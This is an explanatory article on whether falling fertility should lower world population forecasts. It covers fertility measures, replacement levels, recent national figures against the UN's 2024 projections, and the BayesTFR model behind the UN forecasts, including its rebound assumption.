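# Does falling fertility call for lower forecasts of world population?

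## What do fertility rates and population projections measure?

Birth rates have fallen across most of the world since the middle of the twentieth century. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, put the world average at about five children per woman in 1950 and a little above two now. The world's population is still growing. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the current edition of the most widely used population estimates, estimates that the world had 8.2 billion people in 2024 and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slow decline. Demographers disagree about how much the recent fall in births should lower such projections. The disagreement centers on a few measures and what each of them leaves out.

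### The total fertility rate

The simplest measure of births is the crude birth rate, the number of births in a year per 1,000 people. Its weakness is that it depends on the population's age structure. A country with many thirty-year-olds will record many births even if each woman has a small family. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, use crude rates to study more than 250 years of history because these rates go back further and cover more countries than better measures, but they concede that the rates don't separate people's behaviour from the age structure.

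Demographers remove the effect of age structure by counting births separately for women of each age. The age-specific fertility rate is the number of births in a year to women of a given age, divided by the number of women of that age. The total fertility rate (TFR) is the sum of these rates over all childbearing ages. It is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and had children at that year's rate for each age.

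*Replacement fertility, what has it been and what does it mean?* (Smallwood and Chamberlain, 2005), an article for Britain's Office for National Statistics, lists the rates for England and Wales in 2001 for each year of age. The rates, grouped into age bands, add up as follows.

| Age of women | Births per 1,000 women passing through the band | Running total, children per woman |
|---|---|---|
| 14–19 | 141.8 | 0.14 |
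| 20–24 | 345.5 | 0.49 |
| 25–29 | 456.2 | 0.94 |
| 30–34 | 441.2 | 1.38 |
| 35–39 | 206.7 | 1.59 |
| 40–45 | 43.1 | 1.63 |

The TFR was therefore 1.63. This is the number of children women would have on average if they lived through all their childbearing years at the 2001 birth rates. No actual woman does this, because the rates for different ages come from women born at different times. The teenage rates in the table come from women born in the early 1980s, and the rates for the late thirties from women born in the early 1960s.

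### Cohort fertility and the tempo effect

Cohort fertility is the average number of children actually born, over their lifetimes, to women born in the same year. It can't be fully measured until those women reach the end of their childbearing years. *Global age-sex-specific fertility, mortality, healthy life expectancy (HALE), and population estimates*, part of the Global Burden of Disease study, used data up to 2019, so the last women with a complete record up to age 50 were those born in 1969. For younger women, demographers have to estimate the births still to come.

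When women change the age at which they have children, the TFR differs from cohort fertility. Suppose that every woman has exactly two children, at 25 and 28, until those born in 1975 or later have theirs a year later, at 26 and 29. Nobody has a first child in 2000, because the women born in 1974 had theirs in 1999 and those born in 1975 will have theirs in 2001. Second births continue as usual, so the TFR for 2000 is 1. It returns to 2 in 2001, drops to 1 again in 2003, when the women born in 1975 put off their second child, and is 2 every year after that. Cohort fertility is 2 throughout, since every woman still has two children.

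Real postponement is more gradual, and the gap lasts longer. If each year's cohort has its children a tenth of a year later in life than the cohort before, the births of ten cohorts spread over eleven calendar years. The TFR then stays at 2 × 10/11, or about 1.82, while the postponement continues. This temporary drop in the TFR while women postpone births they will have later is called the tempo effect.

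The effect has been large in practice. In *New cohort fertility forecasts for the developed world*, Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng estimated completed family size in 37 developed countries. Their results are consistent with changes in timing having caused most of the low TFRs of the preceding decades. In *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from Wpp 2024*, Gonnella, Kantorova and colleagues (2025) compared the TFR with cohort fertility for all countries. They report that swings in the TFR often had little effect on cohort fertility and never had a sudden one. A low TFR in a single year is therefore ambiguous evidence about how many children women will eventually have.

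However, the postponement of births that causes the tempo effect can also reduce the population. In Smallwood and Chamberlain's model, thirty successive cohorts postpone their births, but each still has enough children to replace itself. The TFR stays below the replacement level for around 60 years, and after a century the population is about 12 per cent smaller than at the start. This is because the generations are spaced further apart, so fewer people are alive at the same time.

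### Replacement fertility

Replacement fertility is the TFR at which each generation is followed by one of equal size. Demographers usually work it out for women alone: a woman replaces herself when she has one daughter who lives long enough to have children in turn. Slightly more boys than girls are born almost everywhere. With 1.05 boys for every girl, a woman needs 2.05 births on average to have one daughter. Some daughters die young, so she needs a few more births to make up for them:

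replacement fertility = (1 + boys born per girl) ÷ (share of girls who survive to childbearing age)

If 97.6 per cent of girls survive to childbearing age, replacement fertility is 2.05 ÷ 0.976 = 2.10 births per woman, the figure most people quote. If 93 per cent survive, it is 2.05 ÷ 0.93 = 2.20.

A full calculation of replacement-level fertility uses the death rate at each age rather than a single survival figure. For England and Wales in 2001, Smallwood and Chamberlain calculated a replacement level of 2.07 children per woman. Dividing the actual TFR of 1.63 by 2.07 gives a net reproduction rate of 0.79, which is the average number of daughters per woman after allowing for deaths. At that rate, each generation of women is 79 per cent as large as the one before, and after three generations it is about half its original size.

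The replacement level varies between countries because mortality and the ratio of boys to girls vary. *Is half the world's population really below 'replacement-rate'?* (Gietel-Basten and Scherbov, 2019) calculates it for every country from United Nations data, with values for 2010–2015 ranging from 2.06 in Luxembourg and Macao to around 2.7 in Chad, Nigeria and the Central African Republic. Its figure for the whole world fell from 2.96 in the early 1950s, when many more girls died in childhood, to 2.29 in 2010–2015. In the Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde gets a lower figure, 2.21, by assuming 1.08 boys per girl and 94 per cent survival (2.08 ÷ 0.94). The difference is probably due partly to the fall in child mortality since 2010–2015 and partly to his use of a single survival figure.

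The UN Population Division estimates the world's current total fertility rate at 2.25 children per woman, which is above replacement level if that level is 2.1 or 2.2, but below it if it is 2.3.

### One step of a projection

To get from birth rates to numbers of people, nearly all demographers use the cohort-component method. They take a population divided by age and sex, move each age group forward in time, remove those who die on the way, add or subtract migrants, and put the newborn in at the bottom. The UN Population Division has projected countries' populations like this since 1963. It now works with single years of age, one calendar year at a time, for 237 countries and areas. At every step the books have to balance:

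population at the end = population at the start + births − deaths + net migration

A simplified country with three age groups and thirty-year steps shows how a population projection works. Suppose each woman has her children at age 30, half of all babies are girls, and the TFR is 1.6. Everyone in the youngest group survives the thirty years, three-quarters of the middle group do, and nobody in the oldest group does. Two million more adults arrive than leave.

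| Age group | Start (millions) | After 30 years (millions) | Where the new figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 100 | 80 | 50 million women turn 30 and have 1.6 children each |
| 30–59 | 80 | 102 | the 100 million aged 0–29 at the start, plus 2 million migrants |
| 60–89 | 40 | 60 | three-quarters of the 80 million aged 30–59 at the start |
| Total | 220 | 242 | |

There were 80 million births and 60 million deaths (all 40 million of the oldest group and 20 million of the middle one), so the new total is 220 + 80 − 60 + 2 = 242 million. The next step repeats the calculation, starting from the right-hand column.

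### Population momentum

In the toy country, no one dies before childbearing and there are equal numbers of boys and girls, so replacement fertility is exactly 2. The country's TFR is a fifth below that, but its population still grew by a tenth because it started with a large number of young people. They grew up and had children while the generation reaching the end of life was still small.

Population momentum is growth or decline that continues after fertility changes, because of the existing age structure. If the toy country has no migration and a TFR of 2 from the first day, momentum alone raises its population from 220 million to 260 million and then to 275 million, where it stays.

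Momentum can also shrink a population. If the TFR stays at 1.6 for two steps, again without migrants, the country has 219 million people, almost the same number as at the beginning. But 64 million are now in the youngest group, 80 million in the middle one and 75 million in the oldest. If women then go back to having two children, the population still falls, to 188 million and then to 176 million. Because their age structures differ, two countries of about the same size, with the same birth rate from then on, end up a hundred million people apart.

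The UN Population Division isolates the effect of age structure with a "momentum" scenario, in which fertility moves immediately to replacement level in 2024, death rates stay fixed and migration stops. Momentum accounts for 79 per cent of the world's projected growth up to 2054, or around 1.4 billion people. In 18 countries and areas, the population is already so old that age structure is likely to be the main cause of decline over the same period.

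England and Wales show how long the delay can be. The TFR there dropped below replacement in 1973, but when Smallwood and Chamberlain wrote three decades later, births had exceeded deaths in every year except 1976. They projected the population with the TFR held at 1.73, constant death rates and no migration. It grew for a few more years, then shrank to 77 per cent of its starting size after 70 years and 63 per cent after 100.

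### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

The toy country's 242 million is a projection, meaning a statement of what follows from certain assumptions. The calculation is correct even if a TFR of 1.6 turns out to be wrong. The UN Population Division makes the same point in its methodology report. It does not regard the cohort-component method as complete on its own, because someone has to project fertility, mortality and migration first. The method only calculates their combined effect.

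A forecast is a projection whose assumptions the forecaster expects to hold, at least approximately. A scenario is a set of assumptions chosen for study, often without any claim that it is likely. *World Population Prospects 2024* contains thirteen scenarios. In one, fertility stays at its 2024 level; in another, girls under 18 have no children from 2024 on. The low-fertility scenario puts every country's TFR half a child below the central path from 2034 onwards. The half child is a round number chosen to show how sensitive the results are to fertility, and it has no probability attached, although people sometimes mistake this scenario for the UN's pessimistic forecast.

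The medium scenario, by contrast, follows the centre of several thousand simulated paths for fertility, mortality and migration, which come from statistical models of how these have changed in the past. The UN Population Division also uses the simulations to compute 2,000 possible populations for each country and derive prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. The 80 per cent interval excludes the highest and lowest tenths of the simulated outcomes. The UN Population Division also puts the chance that world population will peak before 2100 at 80 per cent. Because it gives probabilities like these, it is fair to judge the medium scenario as a forecast. Anyone who thinks the scenario's figures are too high is disputing either its assumptions, above all the future TFR, or the estimates of present births and population from which the calculation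 starts.

### The path to 2100 and the centuries after it

The number of people alive at each date up to 2100 depends a good deal on population momentum, because many of the women who will have children in the next few decades are already alive. If a projection assumes too high a total fertility rate (TFR), it overstates only the number of infants at first, but the error grows once those infants would have become parents. Postponement also matters, because delaying births for long enough reduces the population at any given date even if women eventually have those children.

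Over several centuries, population change depends mainly on whether cohort fertility stays below replacement, and hardly at all on the present age structure or a temporary delay in births. Geruso and Spears emphasise that if fertility stays below replacement, even at a constant level, the decline has no end. Quantitative projections beyond 2100 are rare, according to *Long-term population projections* (2024). The paper extends the cohort-component method past that date and concludes that any stable size the world population might eventually reach would depend on when fertility starts to rise towards replacement. The same drop in the TFR can therefore be a good reason to lower a forecast for 2100 but a weak reason to expect decline in 2400. Expecting decline that far ahead also requires grounds for thinking that women will go on having fewer than about two children each.

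## How far has fertility fallen, and is it lower than was projected?

Almost all of the fall in the world TFR from about five to just over two came after 1970, when it was still 4.8, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), which uses the estimates from *World Population Prospects 2024*. The UN Population Division puts the rate at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024. The fall has slowed from about 0.75 children per woman per decade between 1970 and 1990 to about 0.3 since then.

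Fertility has fallen faster than the UN expected. In 2013 the UN projected that the world's total fertility rate would be 2.4 in 2024 and would reach 2.1 in 2073. It now expects the rate to reach 2.1 in 2050. Annual births peaked at 146 million in 2012 and fell to 132 million in 2024, about the same as in the early 1980s.

| Region | TFR in 1994 | TFR in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 6.06 | 4.26 |
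| Oceania without Australia and New Zealand | 4.46 | 3.00 |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 3.96 | 2.71 |
| Central and Southern Asia | 3.92 | 2.24 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2.98 | 1.80 |
| Europe, Northern America, Australia and New Zealand | 1.63 | 1.48 |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 1.98 | 1.34 |
| World | 2.93 | 2.25 |

In 2024, 131 of the 237 countries and areas in the UN's data had a TFR below 2.1, and 68 per cent of the world's people lived in them. They include India, China, the United States, Brazil and Russia. In another 63 countries, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, the UN expects the TFR to stay at or above 2.1 until at least 2054. These 63 countries have 22 per cent of the world's people but 43 per cent of its births, so the world TFR depends heavily on theirs.

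Fertility has also kept falling in countries where it was already low. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner compare TFRs in 2010 and 2023 for countries that were at 2.1 or less in 2010, and most had dropped further. China went from 1.69 to 1.00, Chile from 1.84 to 1.17, Finland from 1.86 to 1.28 and South Korea from 1.23 to 0.72. Postponed births may account for part of the decline.

### Later declines have been faster

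Demographers call the change from high to low birth rates the fertility transition. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner date it in each country by fitting three straight lines to the crude birth rate: a flat one for the initial high level, a sloping one for the decline, and a flat one for the final low level. The lines meet in the years the transition began and ended. The table groups countries by when their transition began. Incomes are in 2011 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries.

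| Start of the transition | Average length if completed (years) | Average income per person at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1870 | more than 150 | $1,760 |
| 1870–1900 | 90 | $2,923 |
| 1900–1930 | 85 | $1,910 |
| 1930–1960 | 50 | $2,871 |
| 1960–1990 | 35 | $2,844 |
| After 1990 | about 10 | $1,371 |

The ten years in the last row exaggerate the change. A transition that began after 1990 can only count as completed if it was quick, so the average leaves out all the slower ones that are still going on. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner avoid this problem by also measuring how steeply birth rates fall, which doesn't require an end date. Great Britain's crude birth rate fell by 0.36 per 1,000 people a year from 1884, Turkey's by 0.61 from 1959 and Ethiopia's by 0.69 from 1994. At those rates, a drop of 20 births per 1,000 takes 56, 33 and 29 years. Across 128 countries, later transitions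 were steeper even after the two economists adjusted for income and the initial birth rate.

Countries' incomes at the start of the fertility transition show no clear trend in the table before 1990, and only the most recent group of countries was much poorer when its birth rates began to fall. From about 1960, however, those incomes varied more, with some countries entering the transition poor and others quite rich. Income alone is a bad predictor of when a country's birth rate starts to fall, and Fernández-Villaverde and Guner get a much better fit when they add the number of other countries where the decline has already begun. So poverty is now a weaker reason than it once was to expect high fertility to last. A forecast in which fertility in today's high-fertility countries fell at the pace of the early European declines would be much too slow.

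### Recent figures against the 2024 projections

*World Population Prospects 2024* gives estimates through 2023 and projections from 2024 onward. For the countries in the next table, the UN expected the TFR to change by an average of about 0.01 a year or less over the following three decades, so it is also reasonable to compare the 2024 projections with figures for 2025.

The recent figures vary in quality. South Korea's come from its statistical office, as reported by Fortune (2025) for 2024 and through the official data portal KOSIS for 2025. The American figure is from the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds Introduction* (2026), and Singapore's are from *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026), by the journalist Ben Aris. Fernández-Villaverde gives the figures for Turkey, Iran and Colombia in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is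 Worse Than You Think*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He gives Thailand's in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson. The figures for these last four countries are weaker evidence, because they are second-hand and he was using them to argue that the UN's numbers are too high.

| Country | TFR projected for 2024 | Recent figure | Difference |
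|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.73 | 0.75 in 2024, 0.80 in 2025 | +0.02, then +0.07 |
| United States | 1.62 | 1.63 in 2024 | +0.01 |
| Singapore | 0.95 | 0.97 in 2024, 0.87 in 2025 | +0.02, then −0.08 |
| Turkey | 1.62 | 1.48 | −0.14 |
| Iran | 1.68 | 1.44 | −0.24 |
| Thailand | 1.20 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Colombia | 1.63 | 1.06 | −0.57 |
| China | 1.01 | 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025 | not directly comparable |

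For Colombia and Thailand, the recent figure is about a third below the projection. Fertility hardly ever falls that much in a year or two, so most of the gap must come from disagreement about how high fertility already was when the UN made its projection. The UN may have started from too high a level, as Fernández-Villaverde thinks. But registration can also undercount births, because some parents register a child late or not at all. The United Nations Statistics Division (2026) notes that some countries' yearly totals cover births registered that year, including some that occurred earlier. An error in the estimated number of women would also shift the TFR.

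*South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (The Star, 2026) gives China's crude birth rate as 5.6 per 1,000 people. In 2025, South Korea had a crude rate of 5.0 and a TFR of 0.80. If China had the same age structure, its crude rate would imply a TFR of about 0.90, below the projected 1.01. This is only a rough estimate because the two countries' age structures differ.

Fertility in South Korea has been higher than the UN projected. The country had 238,300 births in 2024 and 254,341 in 2025. Births were still rising in August 2026, when there were 23,703, 14 per cent more than the 20,867 that Financial News reported for August 2025. Park Hyun-jeong, an official at the statistical office, attributed the increase in 2024 to more marriages, some of them delayed by the pandemic, and to the large number of people in their early thirties. The size of that age group can't account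 for much of the rise in 2025, because births and the TFR both rose by about 7 per cent that year, and a larger number of women would have raised births but not the TFR.

The rise is also small compared with the earlier fall. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) reports that between 2020 and 2025, annual births per 1,000 women rose from 42.3 to 52.1 at ages 35 to 39, but fell from 78.9 to 73.1 at ages 30 to 34 and from 30.6 to 21.2 at ages 25 to 29. Women would average 0.76 children between the ages of 25 and 39 at the 2020 rates, and 0.73 at the 2025 rates. South Korean women are having their children later, and some of the recent births are probably ones they had put off.

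### Where fertility fell more slowly than expected

The UN's older projections erred in both directions. The UN Population Division names Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Yemen as countries where fertility has declined more slowly than expected. *World Fertility 2024* has a longer list, which omits Ethiopia and adds the Central African Republic, Chad, Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan and Zimbabwe. Both lists use the same estimates, so they probably differ because the UN chose the countries in different ways.

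A decline in fertility can be large even when it is slower than expected. Ethiopia's TFR fell from 7.05 in 1994 to 3.91 in 2024, and Pakistan's fell from 6.01 to 3.55. Over the same period, the TFR fell only from 6.64 to 5.98 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and did not fall in the Central African Republic (5.92 and 5.95). In the most unusual case, Kazakhstan, the TFR was below 2.1 from 1996 to 2003 but above 3.0 from 2020 to 2023.

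In Kenya, Niger, Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia, however, fertility fell slightly faster than the UN expected. The UN gives these declines as one reason why the world TFR is lower than it projected in 2013. The other reasons it gives are that fertility fell in some of the largest countries, above all China, and did not recover in many countries where it was already low.

Where statistics are poor, a departure from the forecast may partly reflect revised estimates rather than a real change in fertility. If a new survey finds more births than demographers had assumed, they raise their estimates for past years too, and the decline then looks slower than expected even if its actual pace hasn't changed.

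### Why the world figure is uncertain

The best way to measure fertility is to count registered births by the age of the mother. Many countries have no complete register, so demographers have to use other sources. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) assembled 55,194 estimates of the total fertility rate for 230 countries and territories between 1950 and 2025. Only 13 per cent come from registers. Censuses provide 44 per cent, surveys 25 per cent, and other published estimates and official statistics the rest.

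About two-thirds of these estimates are indirect: demographers worked them out from census or survey data, without a count of reported births. One such method, reverse survival, starts from the number of children in a census. If there are 950 five-year-olds, and 5 per cent of children die before that age, there must have been about 1,000 births five years earlier. The result is too low if the census missed some young children, and too high if the assumed death rate is above the real one. The two-thirds is a share of all the estimates over 75 years, many of them for the same country and year, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of today's births go uncounted.

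In much of Africa, fertility estimates come from household surveys in which women list all their births and the dates. The samples are limited, and women may leave out a child or give the wrong year. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner warn that the evidence for Africa is thinner than for other regions, and that fertility in some African countries may already be lower than the published figures.

Much of the evidence is also a few years old. When the UN Population Division prepared its 2024 edition, it had fertility rates for 2023 from only 35 of 236 countries and areas, plus the number of births from six more. For 40 of the 236, it had no fertility data collected since 2019. It used statistical models to fill the gaps. If a country's fertility has fallen faster since its last survey than the models assume, the UN's figure will be too high until the next survey.

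In *Peak Human Is Coming Sooner Than You Think*, Nicholas Eberstadt and Norrick (2026) find steep declines in nearly all the countries with the best statistics, and so think that world population could peak much sooner than almost anyone expected. Their evidence is good for those countries, but good birth statistics are most common where fertility is already low, so the argument is weaker for the 63 countries that have 43 per cent of the world's births.

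### Is the world already below replacement?

In Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024), Fernández-Villaverde put the world TFR for 2023 at between 2.1 and 2.2, which he said was below replacement. Aris reports that *Terra Incognita*, a newer paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, makes the same claim for 2026, using a replacement level of about 2.20.

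Well over half of the difference between this date and the UN's comes from the choice of replacement level. The UN expects the world to reach replacement in 2050, but it takes replacement to be a TFR of 2.1. If the TFR falls in a straight line from 2.25 in 2024 to 2.1 in 2050, it passes 2.2 in about 2033.

The remaining dispute is over a small number of births. A TFR of 2.20 instead of 2.25 means about 2.2 per cent fewer births, or 2.9 million out of 132 million. More than half of that difference may already have been found. In 37 countries with recent data, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick count about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN projected. If that is a shortfall for a single year, it lowers the world TFR to about 2.22. To reach 2.20, there would have to be another 1.3 million fewer births elsewhere. If these were all in the 63 countries with persistently high fertility, births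 there would be 2.3 per cent lower and the average TFR would be 3.98 instead of 4.07.

Surveys and models can't measure fertility in those countries to within 2 or 3 per cent, so the UN's figures could easily be too high by enough to make the claim true. They could also easily be too low, which would put the world TFR back at 2.24, though old surveys make it a little more likely that they are too high. If replacement fertility is 2.20, the world is probably at or slightly below it in 2026, but the present data can't establish this.

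The answer also depends on the replacement level used. At 2.15, the claim would be true only if the UN were overestimating births by almost 6 million a year, and the known shortfalls are much smaller. At Gietel-Basten and Scherbov's older figure of 2.29, it would be true even if the UN's estimates were correct.

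## How does the United Nations turn falling fertility into a forecast?

The UN's forecast that the world TFR will reach 2.1 in 2050 comes from BayesTFR, a statistical model its Population Division has used since the 2010 edition of *World Population Prospects*. Before that, an analyst chose one of three standard curves of fertility decline for each country, as Raftery, Alkema and Gerland explain in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (2014). With BayesTFR, the UN estimates a separate curve for each country and adds random variation to produce thousands of possible fertility paths instead of one.

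The model divides a country's fertility history into three phases. In the pre-transition phase, fertility is high and has no downward trend. In the decline phase, it falls to a low level. In the post-transition phase, it fluctuates around a long-run level specific to that country. The UN Population Division considers every country to have left the pre-transition phase, so its projections need formulas only for the other two.

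### The decline phase

During the decline, the expected fall in a country's TFR over the next year depends on how high the TFR is now:

TFR next year = f − g(f) + random deviation

Here f is this year's TFR and g(f) is the expected fall. The function g is a double-logistic curve, which is the difference between two S-shaped curves. In the annual version of the model, which Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery describe in *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate* (2022), it has this form:

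g(f) = d ÷ (1 + exp[−(2 ln 9 ÷ Δ₃) × (f − Δ₄ − Δ₃/2)]) − d ÷ (1 + exp[−(2 ln 9 ÷ Δ₁) × (f − T + Δ₁/2)])

- d is the fastest pace of decline, in children per woman per year.
- T is the TFR at which the decline gets under way. It equals Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄.
- Δ₁ is the drop in the TFR over which the decline speeds up, from about 10 to about 90 per cent of d.
- Δ₂ is the further drop over which the pace stays close to d.
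- Δ₃ is the drop over which the pace slows again, from about 90 to about 10 per cent of d.
- Δ₄ is the TFR at which the decline has nearly stopped.

The constant 9 puts the boundaries at 10 and 90 per cent. All the other values differ between countries. For example, a country might have d = 0.12, Δ₁ = 1, Δ₂ = 1.5, Δ₃ = 3 and Δ₄ = 1.5, so T = 7.

| Current TFR | Expected fall over the next year |
|---|---|
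| 7.0 | 0.012 |
| 6.5 | 0.059 |
| 5.0 | 0.114 |
| 4.0 | 0.097 |
| 3.0 | 0.060 |
| 2.0 | 0.023 |
| 1.5 | 0.012 |
| 1.2 | 0.008 |

As long as this country remains in the decline phase, the model projects a further fall in its TFR, even from 1.2, although the expected fall gets very small at low fertility.

The random deviation allows for years in which fertility falls faster or more slowly than the curve. Liu and colleagues found that these deviations tend to last. In some large countries, the correlation between one year's deviation and the next was about 0.7, so they added a term that carries part of each deviation into the following year. With a value of 0.7, a TFR that drops by 0.05 more than expected this year will, on average, drop by an extra 0.035 next year and 0.025 the year after. Over all later years, the extra drops add up to about 0.12, so in the short run the forecast falls by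 more than the initial unexpected 0.05.

A single family of curves can't fit the fertility decline in every country. *Flexible Modeling of Demographic Transition Processes with a Bayesian Hierarchical B-splines Model* (2023) compares fitted double-logistic curves with the actual declines in Thailand and Zambia, finds a pattern that they miss, and proposes a more flexible curve.

The expected fall also depends only on the level of fertility, not on the calendar year. If later transitions are steeper, as Fernández-Villaverde and Guner found, the forecasts for high-fertility countries could be too high. Past forecasts show no sign of this, however. Ciganda and colleagues found that BayesTFR's forecasts for countries at or above replacement were slightly too low on average.

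### How countries borrow information from each other

The curve has five unknown values per country, and the records used to estimate them are short. When Raftery and colleagues fitted the original model, which worked in five-year steps, most countries had at most twelve data points. With so few points, changing one can change the estimates a lot.

The solution is a hierarchical model, which treats each country's values as draws from a distribution that describes all countries. *Probabilistic Projection of Subnational Total Fertility Rates* (2017) divides the model into three levels: the observation, the country and the world. Each country's estimate is a compromise between its own record and the records of other countries. Suppose the fastest pace of decline averages 0.12 a year across countries, but one country's record alone gives 0.20. If the record and the world distribution are equally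 precise, the estimate is 0.16. If the record is three times as precise, the estimate is 0.18.

The real calculation is more complicated because it estimates the values for all countries together. It uses simulation to draw many sets of values, each consistent with the data. For the 2024 edition, the UN Population Division drew 250,000 decline curves this way. Countries early in their decline have short records, so their forecasts rest mainly on what happened elsewhere at similar levels of fertility. Places with fewer than 90,000 people do not influence the world distribution.

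Since the 2022 edition, the UN has also allowed for errors in past fertility figures. *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018) adds a level to the model that treats each survey, census or register figure as the true TFR plus a bias and a random error, both of which depend on the type of source. Where the sources are poor, the simulated futures start from a range of present-day TFRs. This widens the forecast range, but it can't correct an error that all of a country's sources share.

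### The post-transition phase

To decide when a country's decline has ended, the UN Population Division averages its TFR over five-year periods. Once the average has dropped below 2 and then risen twice in a row, the country enters the post-transition phase, which has a different formula:

TFR in the next period = μ + ρ × (f − μ) + random deviation

- f is the TFR in the current period.
- μ is the country's long-run level.
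- ρ is the persistence, a number between 0 and 1. It is the share of the gap between f and μ that remains after one period.

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process. The formula moves f toward μ, whether f starts above or below it.

Take a country with a TFR of 1.2 and assume a long-run level of 1.6. For the persistence, use 0.89 per five-year period, the value that Raftery and colleagues estimated. The country starts 0.4 below its long-run level. After five years, 89 per cent of that gap remains, so the expected TFR is 1.6 − 0.89 × 0.4 = 1.244. After n periods it is 1.6 − 0.89ⁿ × 0.4:

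- After 10 years (two periods), 79 per cent of the gap remains and the TFR is 1.28.
- After 30 years (six periods), 50 per cent remains and the TFR is 1.40.
- After 75 years (fifteen periods), 17 per cent remains and the TFR is 1.53.

The rebound in this calculation follows from the assumption that μ is higher than the present TFR. The calculation does not take into account family policy, housing or the number of children people want. Other values of μ produce quite different forecasts for the same country.

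| Assumed long-run level (μ) | TFR now | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 1.94 |
| 1.6 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.40 | 1.53 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.03 |

These are averages over many simulated paths. Raftery and colleagues estimated that the random deviation has a standard deviation of 0.10 per five-year period. With μ at 1.6, the 80 per cent prediction interval for the TFR after 30 years is 1.16 to 1.65, and the chance of a TFR of 2.1 or more at that point is about one in 8,000.

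The UN's own estimate also allows for uncertainty about μ and ρ, and is a little higher. In the 24 countries where the TFR was below 1.4 in 2024 and the population had already peaked, the UN Population Division puts the chance of a return to 2.1 within 30 years at 0.1 per cent. The rebound in its projections is therefore partial. Ciganda and colleagues note that the projected average TFR in countries whose populations have already peaked rises only to 1.4 by 2100.

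### Where the rebound comes from

The UN projected rebounds before it used BayesTFR. In the 2008 edition, a TFR below 1.85 rose by 0.05 children per woman every five years until it reached 1.85. Raftery and colleagues replaced this rule with the autoregressive formula and estimated its persistence from the 21 countries that had entered the post-transition phase by 2010, which were 19 European countries, the United States and Singapore. Ciganda and colleagues trace the recovery in the UN's projections to this sample.

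The sample was a weak basis for projections to 2100. It included only countries where fertility had risen, so countries where fertility kept falling had no influence on the result. It also contained only 54 five-year observations, or about 13 years per country. Raftery and colleagues set the long-run fertility level, μ, at 2.1 for every country rather than estimating it.

The demographers Basten, Coleman and Gu objected to the last of these choices in 2012, arguing that Europe's experience was no reason to expect fertility to recover towards replacement in South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan. National statistical agencies there projected lower fertility than the UN did, and surveys of people's intentions gave little sign that they wanted more children.

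Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept this, but they changed the model to accommodate it. They gave each country its own μ and ρ, drawn from a world distribution whose mean could be anything up to 2.1. The projections hardly changed for most of the 21 countries. The exception was Singapore, whose estimated long-run level dropped from 2.1 to 1.5. This gave the critics' claim some support, though it could be tested only in Singapore because none of the other four East Asian economies were in the sample.

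The UN still uses this version, with a larger sample. In the 2024 edition, 39 countries and areas had entered the post-transition phase, 31 of them in Europe. The others are Australia, Barbados, China, Cuba, Hong Kong, Japan, Macao and the United States. Singapore is no longer among them, presumably because revised figures don't show two rises in a row.

Once a country has qualified for the sample, its later fertility counts, even if it falls again. China and Finland are in the sample, although their TFRs have fallen steeply since 2010. Declines like these lower the estimated long-run levels. The UN Population Division now gives the mean of the world distribution as 1.62 children per woman in 2100, with a 95 per cent prediction interval of 1.33 to 1.85. This mean is well below the original 2.1 but well above the present TFR of many countries.

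The selection problem remains for countries outside the sample. South Korea's five-year average fertility has never risen twice in a row, so the country has no post-transition record, and its long-run level has to be estimated from the 39 countries that have one. The increase in births that began in 2024 can't change this until the 2030s, because two more five-year averages are needed to show whether the rise has lasted.

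The UN Population Division defends the assumption by citing studies of fertility increases in many European and East Asian countries. It concedes that such increases are not universal, and where fertility has long been low with no sign of a rise, it projects that fertility will stay low in the near future. It supports this projection with research on the "low fertility trap", the hypothesis that low fertility can sustain itself, for example because people who grow up among small families come to want small families. In *Future Population Trends and Their Measurement* (Gerland, 2024), Patrick Gerland, who led the team that prepared the 2024 edition, describes the typical pattern as a "modest recovery" to a level below replacement.

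These reasons justify giving a rebound some probability, but they are much weaker support for a particular long-run level, especially outside Europe. Part of the European rise came from a slowdown in postponement, which can raise fertility only in a country that has been postponing births and then stops. The level also seems to have been somewhat too high in the past. When Ciganda and colleagues refitted BayesTFR to data from before 1995, 2000 and 2006, it predicted rises on average for countries with a TFR below about 1.66, but actual fertility rose on average only below about 1.5.

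### From fertility to population

For each country still in the decline phase in 2023, the UN Population Division simulates 2,000 future paths of the TFR. Each path follows one of the decline curves, with random deviations, until it switches to the post-transition formula. The date of the switch and the TFR at that point vary from path to path. For countries already in the post-transition phase, the paths follow that formula from the start. The mean of the 2,000 paths is the fertility assumption in the medium scenario.

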